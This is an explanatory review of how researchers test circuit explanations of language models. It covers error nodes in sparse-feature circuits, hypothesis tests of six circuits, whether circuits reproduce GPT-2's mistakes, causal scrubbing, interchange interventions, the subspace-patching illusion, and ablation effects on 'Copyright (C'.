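For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the circuit reads like an algorithm. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help preserve the subject's number across it. People can also make sense of the individual features. Machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of nodes from Pythia-70M on a scale of 0 to 100. On average, they gave the top features for this task 62.3, random features 52.8, and the top neurons for the task 30.2.

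### What the error nodes carry

About 100 nodes account for most of Pythia-70M's performance on the verb-agreement tasks, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2 2B's. These counts leave out the first third of each circuit, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences use different ones. They include error nodes, each of which holds everything about an activation that the dictionary missed and so can carry far more information than a single feature.

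Marks and colleagues therefore tested the circuits again without the error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance a circuit of any size could reach. Removing only those in the attention and MLP layers did less harm. The researchers plot the results without stating the scores, but their checks on the Pythia dictionaries indicate how much the features miss. The errors make up a fairly small share of the variance, yet replacing a residual stream vector with its features alone raises the model's loss by 0.24 to 0.58. The same replacement raises the loss by at most 0.05 for an attention output and 0.15 for an MLP output.

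The behaviour therefore depends on part of the graph that no one can interpret. Marks and colleagues cannot interpret the error nodes directly, so they place them in labelled groups by position in the summary diagrams. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calls what these nodes hold an "uninterpreted remainder" and extends the point to transcoder-based graphs of larger models. In those graphs, the error nodes make the substitute network match the original on a given prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the labelled features produced the output.

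The hand-labelled relative-clause circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21. This is the most damaging number for feature circuits, but it mostly reflects how much labelling the researchers were prepared to do. They tuned the threshold in both models to get a small circuit that scored just above 0.2, which is why the 86-node circuit in Pythia and the 223-node circuit in Gemma have the same score. The score does support the narrower complaint that readers take the labelled diagram as the explanation, even though the diagram leaves out most of the behaviour.

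### Five prompts in GPT-2 small

Researchers replicated the method on GPT-2 small to see whether it could explain single predictions on ordinary phrases. They had no second prompt for comparison, so they scored each feature by its activation times the gradient of the loss, which approximates the effect of setting the feature to zero. They corrected the edges for indirect paths, as in the original method. As a check, they confirmed that on "Copyright (C" the method picked out a feature they had already found by other means, one for words beginning with C.

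For each of five prompts, they then looked at the highest-scoring final node, which is the feature that the method ranked as the main immediate cause of the output. They described each node by the tokens it promoted most on that prompt.

| Prompt | Model's top token | What the top final node promoted |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various Michaels |
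| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" (6%) | "question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | Code |

By the team's count, only the parenthesis node and the "question" node matched the model's actual next token. Tracing back from these two nodes did not help explain the output. Of the three nodes that most affected the parenthesis node, two had no clear meaning and the third concerned casual exclamations. The three behind the "question" node were also two unclear nodes and one for casual exclamations, and two of them were among the three behind the parenthesis node. If a node feeds strongly into both a closing parenthesis and the word "question", its label can hardly explain why the model chose one over the other.

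The team concluded that ordinary autoencoder features, each fitted to one place in the network, do not combine into full explanations, and suggested cross-layer transcoders to fix this. They still thought that ablating individual features with a clear meaning had sensible effects.

### Does an uninformative final node undermine the graph?

The team focused on the final nodes because earlier nodes in a graph can affect the output only through them. The team argued that if a final node does not explain the output, the nodes leading to it cannot either. For example, if a reader cannot see why a "code" feature should lead to "hello", learning what activated that feature will not help.

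That does not follow, because many nodes in a transformer contribute to the logits at once. The team described one final node per prompt, so another node with a smaller score could have supplied the reason.

A final node can also be part of a good explanation even if it is uninformative alone. In the Dallas graph described earlier, "say a capital" does not single out Austin, but it explains the answer when combined with the "Texas" features. Similarly, "surnames of various Michaels" and a basketball feature would together explain "Jordan", so counting that prompt as a failure is harsh unless the graph contains no such second feature.

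The scoring may also favour generic nodes. Without a second prompt for comparison, a feature's score includes everything it does to help the prediction, even effects it would have on almost any text. The team also scored nodes by their effect on the loss, which a feature can lower by making competing tokens less likely. A list of the tokens it promotes would not show this.

The argument is too strong as stated, but a weaker version holds. To explain the output, a graph needs a set of final nodes that together single it out, and upstream nodes that explain why those final nodes are active. The parenthesis and "question" graphs are the better evidence for this version, because in both the final node was informative but the graph did not explain why it was active. This evidence shows that the method can fail on simple text, but a reading of three upstream nodes for each of two prompts is far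 too little to estimate how often.

A possible counterexample comes from Marks and colleagues, who ran a version of their method that also sets features to zero, without a second prompt, on thousands of automatically selected behaviours in Pythia-70M. In one of the resulting graphs, the model continues a numbered sequence. One feature detects that "A" has occurred again after an earlier "A3", and copies the 3. Succession features, which advance a number or letter by one, then turn the 3 into a 4. A reader can follow this account from beginning to end, but it is still untested, because Marks and colleagues call the evaluation of these graphs an open problem.

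### Statistical tests of six circuits

Neither side can settle the matter by choosing examples. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, set out criteria for an ideal circuit and tested six circuits against them. Two were synthetic circuits in transformers whose weights a compiler called Tracr had generated from short programs, so the true circuits were known. The other four came from trained models. Two of these were in GPT-2 small, the Mary-and-John circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two were in small transformers, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences and a docstring circuit that predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

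There were three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random input, the circuit should outscore the full model about as often as the model outscores the circuit. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either side of one half.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, the scores of the remaining network should bear no statistical relation to the scores of the full model. If they do, the remainder still holds information relevant to the task.
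- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. To learn how much a useless edge matters, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change, repeating this at least 1,000 times. An edge of the real circuit should cause a larger change than 90% of these.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
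| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Mary-and-John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main results list the circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges matter more than the added ones. Both circuits from GPT-2 small, the largest of the models, failed every test.

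These results are less damning than they look in the table. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse than the full model, but not by how much, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails. The Mary-and-John circuit beat the full model on 24% of inputs, and the other three discovered circuits did so on 10% or fewer. The independence failures are harder to dismiss, because they mean the rest of the network still tracks the task after the circuit is removed. Passing a test means only that the researchers found no evidence against the circuit. They did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

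The circuits did well when Shi and colleagues compared them with random ones. The two circuits from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, which rules out luck. But the researchers could delete about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of the edges of the Mary-and-John circuit, without making either less faithful. Someone who studies the greater-than diagram to learn why the model gave an answer is therefore studying many connections the circuit doesn't need.

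Ablating a circuit was a poor test of its quality. Ablating either GPT-2 circuit with values from another prompt hurt performance more than ablating the whole model that way. This did not happen when activations were set to zero.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

Most tests of circuits average over prompts that the model usually gets right. But a circuit that captures how a model reaches its answers should also make the same mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit's choice with the model's on each prompt and reported agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

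GPT-2 small gave the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 Mary-and-John prompts. A circuit could reproduce none of these errors and still agree with the model on more than 99% of the prompts. The table shows four circuits under mean ablation. The first is the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, and automated search methods found the others.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
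|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The task has only two possible names, so the manual circuit gives the right answer on about 85% of the model's errors. Doing better than the model on these inputs makes the circuit a worse explanation of the model. The failure to reproduce errors can't be blamed on searching only for correct answers, because all three automated methods aimed to match the model's full output distribution, including its mistakes.

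Having too few errors in the search data may explain only part of why the circuits reproduce wrong answers less often than right ones. Zhang and colleagues searched for a circuit in Gemma-2 2B using examples from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 38.4% of those examples were errors. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the right choices but only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the Mary-and-John task raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

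Errors may also be harder to reproduce because they tend to be near-ties, which any small disturbance will flip. This explains some of the gap. On ARC-Challenge, a Llama 3.1 8B circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 54.9% of the wrong answers but only 46.7% of equally close right answers, reversing the gap. On the Mary-and-John task, the gap remained in every configuration after the same correction for closeness. The docstring task had one clear exception to the general pattern, an EAP-IG circuit that reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

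The researchers then searched for attention heads that the manual circuit had left out, restoring them at particular token positions, and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, these additions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors, so the circuit's larger size alone does not explain the improvement.

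The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original. Feeding the changed signal from the S-Inhibition Heads into the original circuit's name movers was enough to reproduce the error in 120 of these cases. Part of the change in that signal came from the object in the sentence. When the researchers altered the added heads' input at the object's position, as if the sentence had said "gave a snack to" instead of "gave a bone to", the output changed to the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. GPT-2 small sometimes outputs the wrong name partly because of the object being given, and the published diagram has no path for that influence.

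This finding is only weak evidence against the labels. The inhibition heads and name movers performed the functions that Wang and colleagues had attributed to them, and produced a wrong name because their inputs had changed. The finding does count against the claim that the 26 heads determine the answer. The labelled roles correctly implied that repeating both names would cause mistakes, but most of the model's mistakes on ordinary prompts depend on heads outside the circuit.

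### Are the dictionaries and search methods to blame?

Defenders of circuits can reply that each of these failures is specific to a particular tool. The synthetic circuits passed every test, so a good circuit can pass them. Restoring omitted heads recovered most of the missing errors. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks and colleagues say, without giving numbers, that circuits built with better autoencoders generally assigned a smaller share of the total effect to error nodes.

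Arora and colleagues provide stronger support by doing without a dictionary. They returned to the same verb-agreement tasks, this time in Llama 3.1 8B, and used MLP neurons as nodes. Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half the performance. Arora and colleagues made two changes:

- They measured neurons directly after the MLP's nonlinear function, where each one is a separate unit, rather than after the projection back to the residual stream. This alone made circuits about 100 times smaller.
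- They replaced the averaged gradient with a method called RelP. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear while it traces effects backwards, by freezing quantities such as attention weights at their values on the prompt.

About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, measured on the unmodified model. Neurons are parts of the network itself, so the circuit has no error nodes. The comparison with the earlier counts is inexact because the models differ, but a gap this large suggests that much of the problem came from the choice of units and the way of scoring them.

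This reply addresses the error nodes better than the missing reasons. A circuit of 200 neurons still needs 200 labels, even if its faithfulness is near 1, and raters found neurons much harder to interpret than features. The rated neurons came from various places in Pythia, so the ratings may not apply to the ones in Llama. The reply is also weaker against the results on mistakes, where one manual circuit and the circuits from three search methods all fell short on the Mary-and-John task. The circuit with by far the most edges did best, which suggests that a graph that covers the mistakes may be too large to read.

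The best evidence that features from the original method have meaningful labels comes from an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses. In the training biographies, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and the classifier mostly learned gender. The researchers then read through the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. On biographies balanced by gender, accuracy at identifying the profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's agreement with the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

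Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing, and choosing 55 features with the help of the true gender labels did no better than choosing them by reading. The feature labels therefore passed a demanding test with a proper control. But a sceptic can accept this result and still doubt that the subgraphs explain the output, because the procedure used only the list of features and never the edges between them.

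## The case for testing a node's meaning, not only its importance

A third group of researchers argues that the labels given to nodes need their own experiments, because faithfulness and completeness scores don't depend on the labels, and neither do the strict tests that Shi and colleagues ran on six circuits. The expected result of each experiment should follow from the label and would differ if the label were wrong. They don't assume that published labels would pass or fail.

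Their basic experiment swaps a node's value for another one instead of removing it.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a small network adds three digits, a, b and c. One researcher thinks that node N holds a + b and that the network later adds c. Another thinks that N holds b + c and that the network later adds a. Suppose the first is right.

Ablating N cannot settle the disagreement, because setting N to its average ruins the total, as both researchers expected. A circuit that contains N also scores equally well whichever label N is given.

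The researchers can settle the disagreement by copying N's value from another input. They run the network on the base input (2, 3, 4), which adds up to 9, but give N the value it takes on a source input, (5, 1, 9). The output should be (5 + 1) + 4 = 10 if N holds a + b, and 2 + (1 + 9) = 12 if N holds b + c. The network outputs 10, so the second label is wrong. The first researcher's correct prediction can't be explained by the swap having no effect, which would give 9, or by it copying the whole source input, which would give 15.

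A single swap can mislead because the wrong label sometimes implies the same output as the correct one. With (6, 1, 8) as the source, for example, both imply 11. Over many swaps of random digits, the wrong label implies the right output 6.7% of the time, while the correct label always does.

The researchers can also make swaps that should leave the output unchanged. If N holds a + b, putting its value from (1, 4, 9) into the base run should have no effect, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. If N holds b + c, the same should be true of its value from (8, 1, 6), because 1 + 6 = 3 + 4. But this second swap puts a 9 into N, and the output rises from 9 to 13.

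Causal scrubbing uses swaps that should leave the behaviour alone. Causal abstraction also uses swaps that should change the output in a particular way.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 write-up by Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues at the AI safety organisation, gives a general algorithm:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph. Each of its nodes stands for a quantity with a meaning, such as "a + b", and corresponds to one node of the network.
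2. Pick a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
3. Look at the nodes that feed into the current one. For each node with a label, pick a random input on which the labelled quantity has the same value as before, and take the activation from that input.
4. For nodes that have no place in the hypothesis, take the activations from a random input.
5. Apply steps 3 and 4 again to whatever feeds each labelled node, back to the start of the network.
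6. Repeat this for many reference inputs and average the loss.

The algorithm makes every swap that the hypothesis permits, all in the same run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. Researchers usually report the share of performance that the hypothesis recovers:

Performance recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_model)

L_model is the network's ordinary loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_baseline is its loss with all the relevant information removed.

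A wrong label can still score well above zero. In the three-digit example, suppose the researchers swap only N and measure squared error. With random digits, the label "b + c" gives an average error of 24.75, and pairing outputs with random totals gives 49.5. The wrong label recovers half the performance because both it and the right label include b. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports a similar exercise with four digits and all 24 orders of addition. Hypotheses equivalent to the true order had no error, and the error grew as more steps were wrong. So the score can be useful for ranking hypotheses even when its absolute value is hard to interpret.

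### The induction heads

The first application of causal scrubbing to a language model counted against a well-known explanation of induction heads. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examines a small model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". According to the explanation, when "urs" appears a second time, an induction head in the second layer attends to the token that followed it the first time, "ley", and copies that token to the output. A head in the first layer makes this possible by marking each token with the one before it.

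This account implies that the induction heads' values (what they copy) should depend only on the token they attend to, their queries (what they search for) only on the current token, and their keys (what they match the queries against) only on the previous-token head. To test this, the researchers replaced every other input to these heads with input from unrelated text. They scored the result against a baseline in which running the two induction heads entirely on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213.

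The claim about values recovered 90% of that difference, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. All three together recovered only 35%. The researchers then revised the hypothesis four times:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Also uses the average attention that all first-layer heads pay to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
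| Also leaves four first-layer heads unaltered when forming queries and keys | 91% |
| Instead of leaving those heads unaltered, treats three of them, in the queries, as attending only to the current token | 86% |

The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91% because it makes more specific claims and so permits more swaps. An ordinary ablation would have shown only that the induction heads matter. The usual explanation of how these heads work scored 35%, so it leaves out much of what this model does, such as matching on several tokens at once.

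These scores are better evidence of which routes information takes than of what the nodes mean. In each hypothesis the nodes pass on whatever they receive, so the experiments tested which information has to reach the heads, but did not test any interpretation of what the heads compute from it.

### The bracket checker

Redwood Research's other study did test labels. It examined a transformer with three layers of two heads each that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and no closing bracket comes before its partner. The researchers proposed that two heads check the count and a third checks the order.

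This hypothesis recovered 88% of the performance. The researchers then changed the first label to "the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening bracket", and the score rose to 93%. They observe that they could not have known from the 88% alone that the first label was incomplete. The two properties go together in most strings, so a label that names only one of them lowers the score only a little.

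More detailed hypotheses scored lower. One that also specified how the counting heads get their information from an earlier head scored 88%. One that instead specified how the third head checks each position scored 84%, and one with both additions scored 72%. Some of this decline is expected, because testing the final hypothesis mixes activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run, and slight inaccuracies add up.

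The 72% hypothesis has a loss of 1.22, which is worse than a constant guess. About 26% of the strings balance, and a model that ignored the brackets and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.573, or 87% recovered on the same scale. Both percentages are high because the study's baseline was the loss with randomly shuffled answers, which is 4.30 because the network is so confident. The 72% therefore shouldn't be read as "nearly three-quarters explained". Redwood Research later acknowledged that the write-up should have included the comparison with a constant guess. The altered network still distinguishes balanced strings from unbalanced ones but is far too confident, and rescaling its outputs would probably make it much better than a constant guess.

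A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, admitted to not really knowing what the percentages meant, and suggested judging an explanation by its uses, such as whether it helps someone construct inputs that fool the model. Shlegeris later came to doubt that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of non-toy networks, but still considered the metric the most reasonable one available. However, a researcher who applied the method to toy networks trained on modular arithmetic found that the published explanations held up well.

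Few people have adopted causal scrubbing, and later work on sparse models validated circuits with mean ablation instead. Shlegeris says few use it because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad. It can also be very slow, because the number of paths through a densely connected graph may grow exponentially.

### Wrong hypotheses that pass

A high score does not prove that a label is right. If two properties always occur together in the test data, no permitted swap can separate them, so a node that detects one will pass the test even when it is labeled as a detector of the other. A hypothesis can also look better than it is if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

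Averaging performance over inputs can also hide a false claim. *Practical pitfalls* gives the example of a network that should output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, but has only learned to repeat the first bit, so it is right half the time. To test the false claim that the network repeats the second bit, causal scrubbing keeps the second bit fixed and randomises the first. The network is still right half the time, so the claim recovers 100% of the performance, because the swaps help on some inputs exactly as much as they hurt on others. Researchers can address this by looking at the loss on individual inputs, or by letting an adversary choose the permitted swaps that do the most damage. The problem matters most for behaviours that the model performs poorly.

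A vague hypothesis can also easily score well. At the extreme, someone could claim that every node carries the entire input. This claim allows no swaps between different inputs, so the network runs normally and the score is perfect.

### Causal abstraction

The vague hypothesis does much worse if researchers also intervene on the proposed algorithm and compare the results with the network's. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind this approach. The researcher needs a high-level model, which is a small program whose variables have meanings, and a mapping between the program and the network. The mapping pairs each variable with a set of nodes and translates their activations into the variable's values. For the three-digit network, the program has a variable S = a + b and outputs S + c, and the mapping pairs S with N.

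An interchange intervention then makes the same swap in both. The researcher runs the program on the base input with S set to its source value, runs the network on the base input with N set to its source value, and compares the two outputs. The score is the share of swaps on which they agree:

Interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps with matching outputs) / (all swaps tested)

Interchange accuracy is 100% for the label "a + b" and 6.7% for the wrong label, "b + c". The wrong label scored 50% under causal scrubbing because squared error gives partial credit for near misses, while interchange accuracy counts only exact matches. If every source input is the same as its base input, the swaps change nothing, and interchange accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs on which the network and the program agree.

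Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that has two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The obvious program checks each pair and then compares the two results. If the base input is (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square) and the source input is (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), exactly one pair matches in each, so both answers are "false". But if the program runs on the base with the second pair's result taken from the source, it compares two matches and answers "true". A network that follows the program must also switch to "true" when the researcher replaces the values of the corresponding neurons with their values from the source.

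They designed the weights of a small network to implement this program, and confirmed that the network and the program agreed on every possible swap, including the 531,441 combinations that took the two intermediate results from separate sources. This shows that the definition works as intended, but it isn't evidence about trained networks, where nobody knows in advance which neurons to pair with which variable.

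For trained networks, researchers often use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation vector so that a variable can correspond to one or a few directions that span many neurons. A network trained on the shapes task also fitted the program under such a rotation. A poor score is harder to interpret. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that a researcher who tests the wrong alignments may miss real causal structure.

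Some of the evidence for circuit labels already resembles this kind of test, such as the swap of "Texas" features for "California" ones and the reversal of the position signal in the Mary-and-John circuit. These results support a label better than any faithfulness score does.

### Matching outputs and matching responses

Two circuits can give the same outputs as a network and still differ in how well they describe its workings. In one toy experiment, researchers found two small subcircuits that matched the full network's outputs equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. To choose between them, they changed a node shared by the full network and a subcircuit, then compared the effect on each one's output. They also changed nodes found only in the full network, which should have had little effect if the subcircuit was a complete explanation. Both tests used normal and extreme values.

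One subcircuit followed the full network's responses slightly more closely than the other when the shared nodes had normal values. Extreme values in the shared nodes barely helped distinguish the subcircuits, because the network's units flatten out at high activations and most subcircuits responded alike. Normal values outside the subcircuits had little effect, but extreme ones changed the network's behaviour so much that every subcircuit failed.

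The experiment therefore found a difference between candidates that had tied on outputs alone, but it was too small for the researchers to conclude which was better. It is unclear how much the failures under extreme values matter, because a circuit might correctly describe the network's normal operation without describing states the network never enters. The comparison also assumed that a node does the same job in the subcircuit as in the full network.

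Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show on a larger scale that we can learn little about a model's algorithm from its outputs. Their task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six procedures for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so we cannot tell from accuracy whether a model sorts or counts.

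Sun and Toneva found that internal representations could distinguish networks that sort from networks that count. They measured how often one network's representations were as close to those of another network as to those of its own variants, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This method needs no labels, so it can suggest that two networks work alike without identifying what either one does. Sun and Toneva caution that a network must fit a proposed algorithm to be running it, but that a fit does not guarantee this, partly because more than one algorithm may fit the same network.

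### Success through a dormant pathway

The best-known objection to interchange interventions concerns the directions that distributed alignment search finds. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction can change the output just as its label implies, even when the network does not use that direction to carry the information.

To patch a direction v (a vector of length 1) from prompt A into prompt B, the researcher changes B's activation as follows:

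patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Here p_A and p_B are the lengths of the two activations along v. Everything at right angles to v keeps its value from B.

Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later part of the network uses it. The second would change the output if it were active, but it is 0 on both prompts. For example, A's activation might be (4, 0) and B's (0, 0). If the researcher copies the entire activation from A, the second coordinate stays at 0 and the output does not change. Now let v point diagonally, halfway between the two axes. Patching along v moves B's activation to (2, 2), which makes the second coordinate active and changes the output. The patch has turned a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, although in the ordinary network neither coordinate both differs between the prompts and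 affects the output.

A search that rewards a direction for changing the output is likely to find such diagonals. MLP layers contain many of them because their output weights ignore many directions in the large hidden vector. In the Mary-and-John task, Makelov and colleagues found one in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Patching that direction made the layer appear to represent the position of the names. They argue that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network probably contains a direction like this, and they consider it implausible that all these layers represent the information passed between those parts.

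The same effect may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. They slightly change one weight matrix, and the model then states a false fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is roughly equivalent to patching a single direction, so it too can work by activating a dormant pathway.

They do not reject the method altogether. On the same task, they found a direction that does carry the position of the names, and confirmed it with further experiments on the mechanism. They think patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than patches inside an MLP.

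In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but still credit the examples with advancing the field.

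The reply is right that a direction isn't spurious merely because later layers ignore part of it, since almost any direction in an MLP's hidden layer has such a part. But the direction in the two-coordinate example is still spurious, because the rest of it is inactive on both prompts. A researcher can check for this by removing the ignored part and patching again. In the example, this leaves only the second coordinate, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. If the effect had remained, the direction would have been carrying some of the information. Copying the whole activation is another useful check, although finding no effect could also mean that two real signals cancel out.

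### How flexible may the mapping be?

A second objection applies even when the patched activations are ordinary. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if researchers place no limits on the mapping between activations and the algorithm's variables.

Suppose, for example, that each input to the three-digit network produces a different activation pattern in some layer. A flexible enough mapping can then recover all three digits from the pattern, calculate b + c, and output the result as the variable that the layer "represents". To carry out a swap, it recovers the digits of both inputs, computes the proposed algorithm's output, and selects an activation pattern that makes the later layers produce that total. Every swap succeeds, whichever algorithm the researcher proposed, because the mapping does the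 arithmetic.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used sufficiently powerful mappings to reach 100% interchange accuracy on the Mary-and-John task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Readers therefore can't interpret an accuracy figure unless the researcher also reports what kind of mapping produced it.

Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations, because they assume that networks store concepts as directions. This rules out the mapping that does the arithmetic, but the test then depends on that assumption, which may be false for some concepts. Simple mappings can also mislead, as the MLP direction in the Mary-and-John task did. A more direct safeguard is to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network. If the label scores as well there, the score does not depend on anything the network learned in training.

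## When ablation lowers the expected tokens and raises unrelated ones

An interchange intervention requires a proposed algorithm to compare the network with, and nobody has one for most predictions on ordinary text. Researchers usually have only a short label and a list of the tokens whose probabilities rose or fell when they ablated the labelled part. If the label is "C-words", they hope the ablation will make C-words less likely and change little else. Often the expected tokens become less likely, but tokens with no obvious connection to the label become more likely.

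A rise in unrelated tokens doesn't always count against the ablated component's label. Some probabilities rise only because others have fallen. The ablation may also have damaged the model in ways that any ablation of that size would. Or the component may promote some tokens and suppress others, while the label covers only the promotion. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* (Udell, 2024), a small study, has examples of all three and includes enough of the raw numbers to tell them apart.

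### Four paths behind "Copyright (C"

To find out which features make the model continue "Copyright (C" with ")", Udell built a graph in four steps:

1. Attach a sparse autoencoder to the residual stream at each of the model's 12 layers.
2. Run the prompt with one feature set to zero.
3. Record how much each feature in the next layer's autoencoder changes. Each change is an edge with a positive or negative sign.
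4. Repeat this for every feature, keep the largest edges, and discard any that do not link up with others into a longer path.

After zeroing a feature, Udell applied only the resulting change to the original activation, which preserved the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. The method is much slower than the gradient estimates of Marks and colleagues, but it measures each effect directly. Udell also tested, for one pair of features, whether zeroing was too drastic to be informative about milder changes. Scaling the earlier feature up and down changed the later one almost linearly, with a single jump.

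Udell obtained four separate graphs and labelled them from the passages that activate their features and the tokens that those features promote or suppress. One graph concerned parentheticals, two concerned words beginning with C, and one concerned acronyms. Two features in the final layer appeared in both the acronym graph and one of the C-words graphs. The C-words path strongly raised them and the acronym path strongly lowered them. So at least one path worked partly by suppression, although none of the labels reflects this.

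To test a label, Udell wrote a new prompt that fitted it, zeroed one feature per layer along the path, and listed the eight largest gains and losses in probability. As a control, Udell zeroed feature number 0 in each of the same layers. The control matches the labelled features in number and layer, but it is a single arbitrary set, and its features may not have been as active.

### Parentheses

The parentheses path has one feature in each of layers 3 to 7. The test prompt was "In a Lisp dialect, every expression begins with ( and ends with". Changes are in percentage points.

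| Token | Before | Path ablated | Control ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ")" | 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| ")." | 14.9% | −14.9 | −2.3 |
| ")," | 4.8% | −4.8 | −0.9 |
| "." | 3.8% | +0.4 | +3.4 |
| "," | 3.0% | −1.7 | +1.6 |
| "a" | 1.8% | +6.5 | not listed |
| "(" | 1.7% | +32.6 | −0.4 |

Ablating the path nearly eliminates the closing parentheses, while the control removes few of them. This is good evidence that the path supports closing a parenthesis. Unexpectedly, the probability of an opening parenthesis rises from 1.7% to 34.3%, making it the most likely token in the table.

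Part of that rise is arithmetic. The three commonest closing tokens held 61.9% of the probability. If the ablation had removed them and left every other logit alone, the remaining tokens would have kept their proportions and shared out the whole 100%. The new probability of "(" would have been

1.7% / (1 − 0.619) ≈ 4.5%

It was 34.3%, so rescaling explains only a small part of the change. The rest must come from a change in logits.

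Comparing two tokens shows this without rescaling, because the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Before the ablation, "(" and "a" were about equally likely. Afterwards, "(" was about four times as likely as "a" (34.3% against 8.3%), so its logit rose by about 1.5 relative to that of "a".

The opposite mistake is to assume that every token that gained probability had been suppressed before the ablation. The full stop gained 0.4 points, but rescaling alone would have taken it from 3.8% to about 10%. Its logit fell relative to that of "a", so the ablation removed something that had been favouring the full stop over "a".

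The rise in "(" may also be related to the label. Writers close a parenthesis much more often than they open another inside it, so a signal that a parenthesis is open could raise ")" and lower "(". Both changes under ablation would then come from the loss of one function, and "parentheticals" would be a vague label for it rather than a wrong one. But the prompt could also explain the rise. The words "begins with ( and ends with" make a bracket of some kind likely, and a model that can no longer produce the closing one may repeat the opening one. One prompt is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Ablating the path on ordinary sentences with an open parenthesis would help, because nothing in them makes another "(" especially likely.

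### Acronyms

The acronym path has one feature in each of layers 4 to 10. On "Foreign Direct Investment (F", the model gives "DI" a probability of 99.9%. Ablating the path cut this by 80.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the control.

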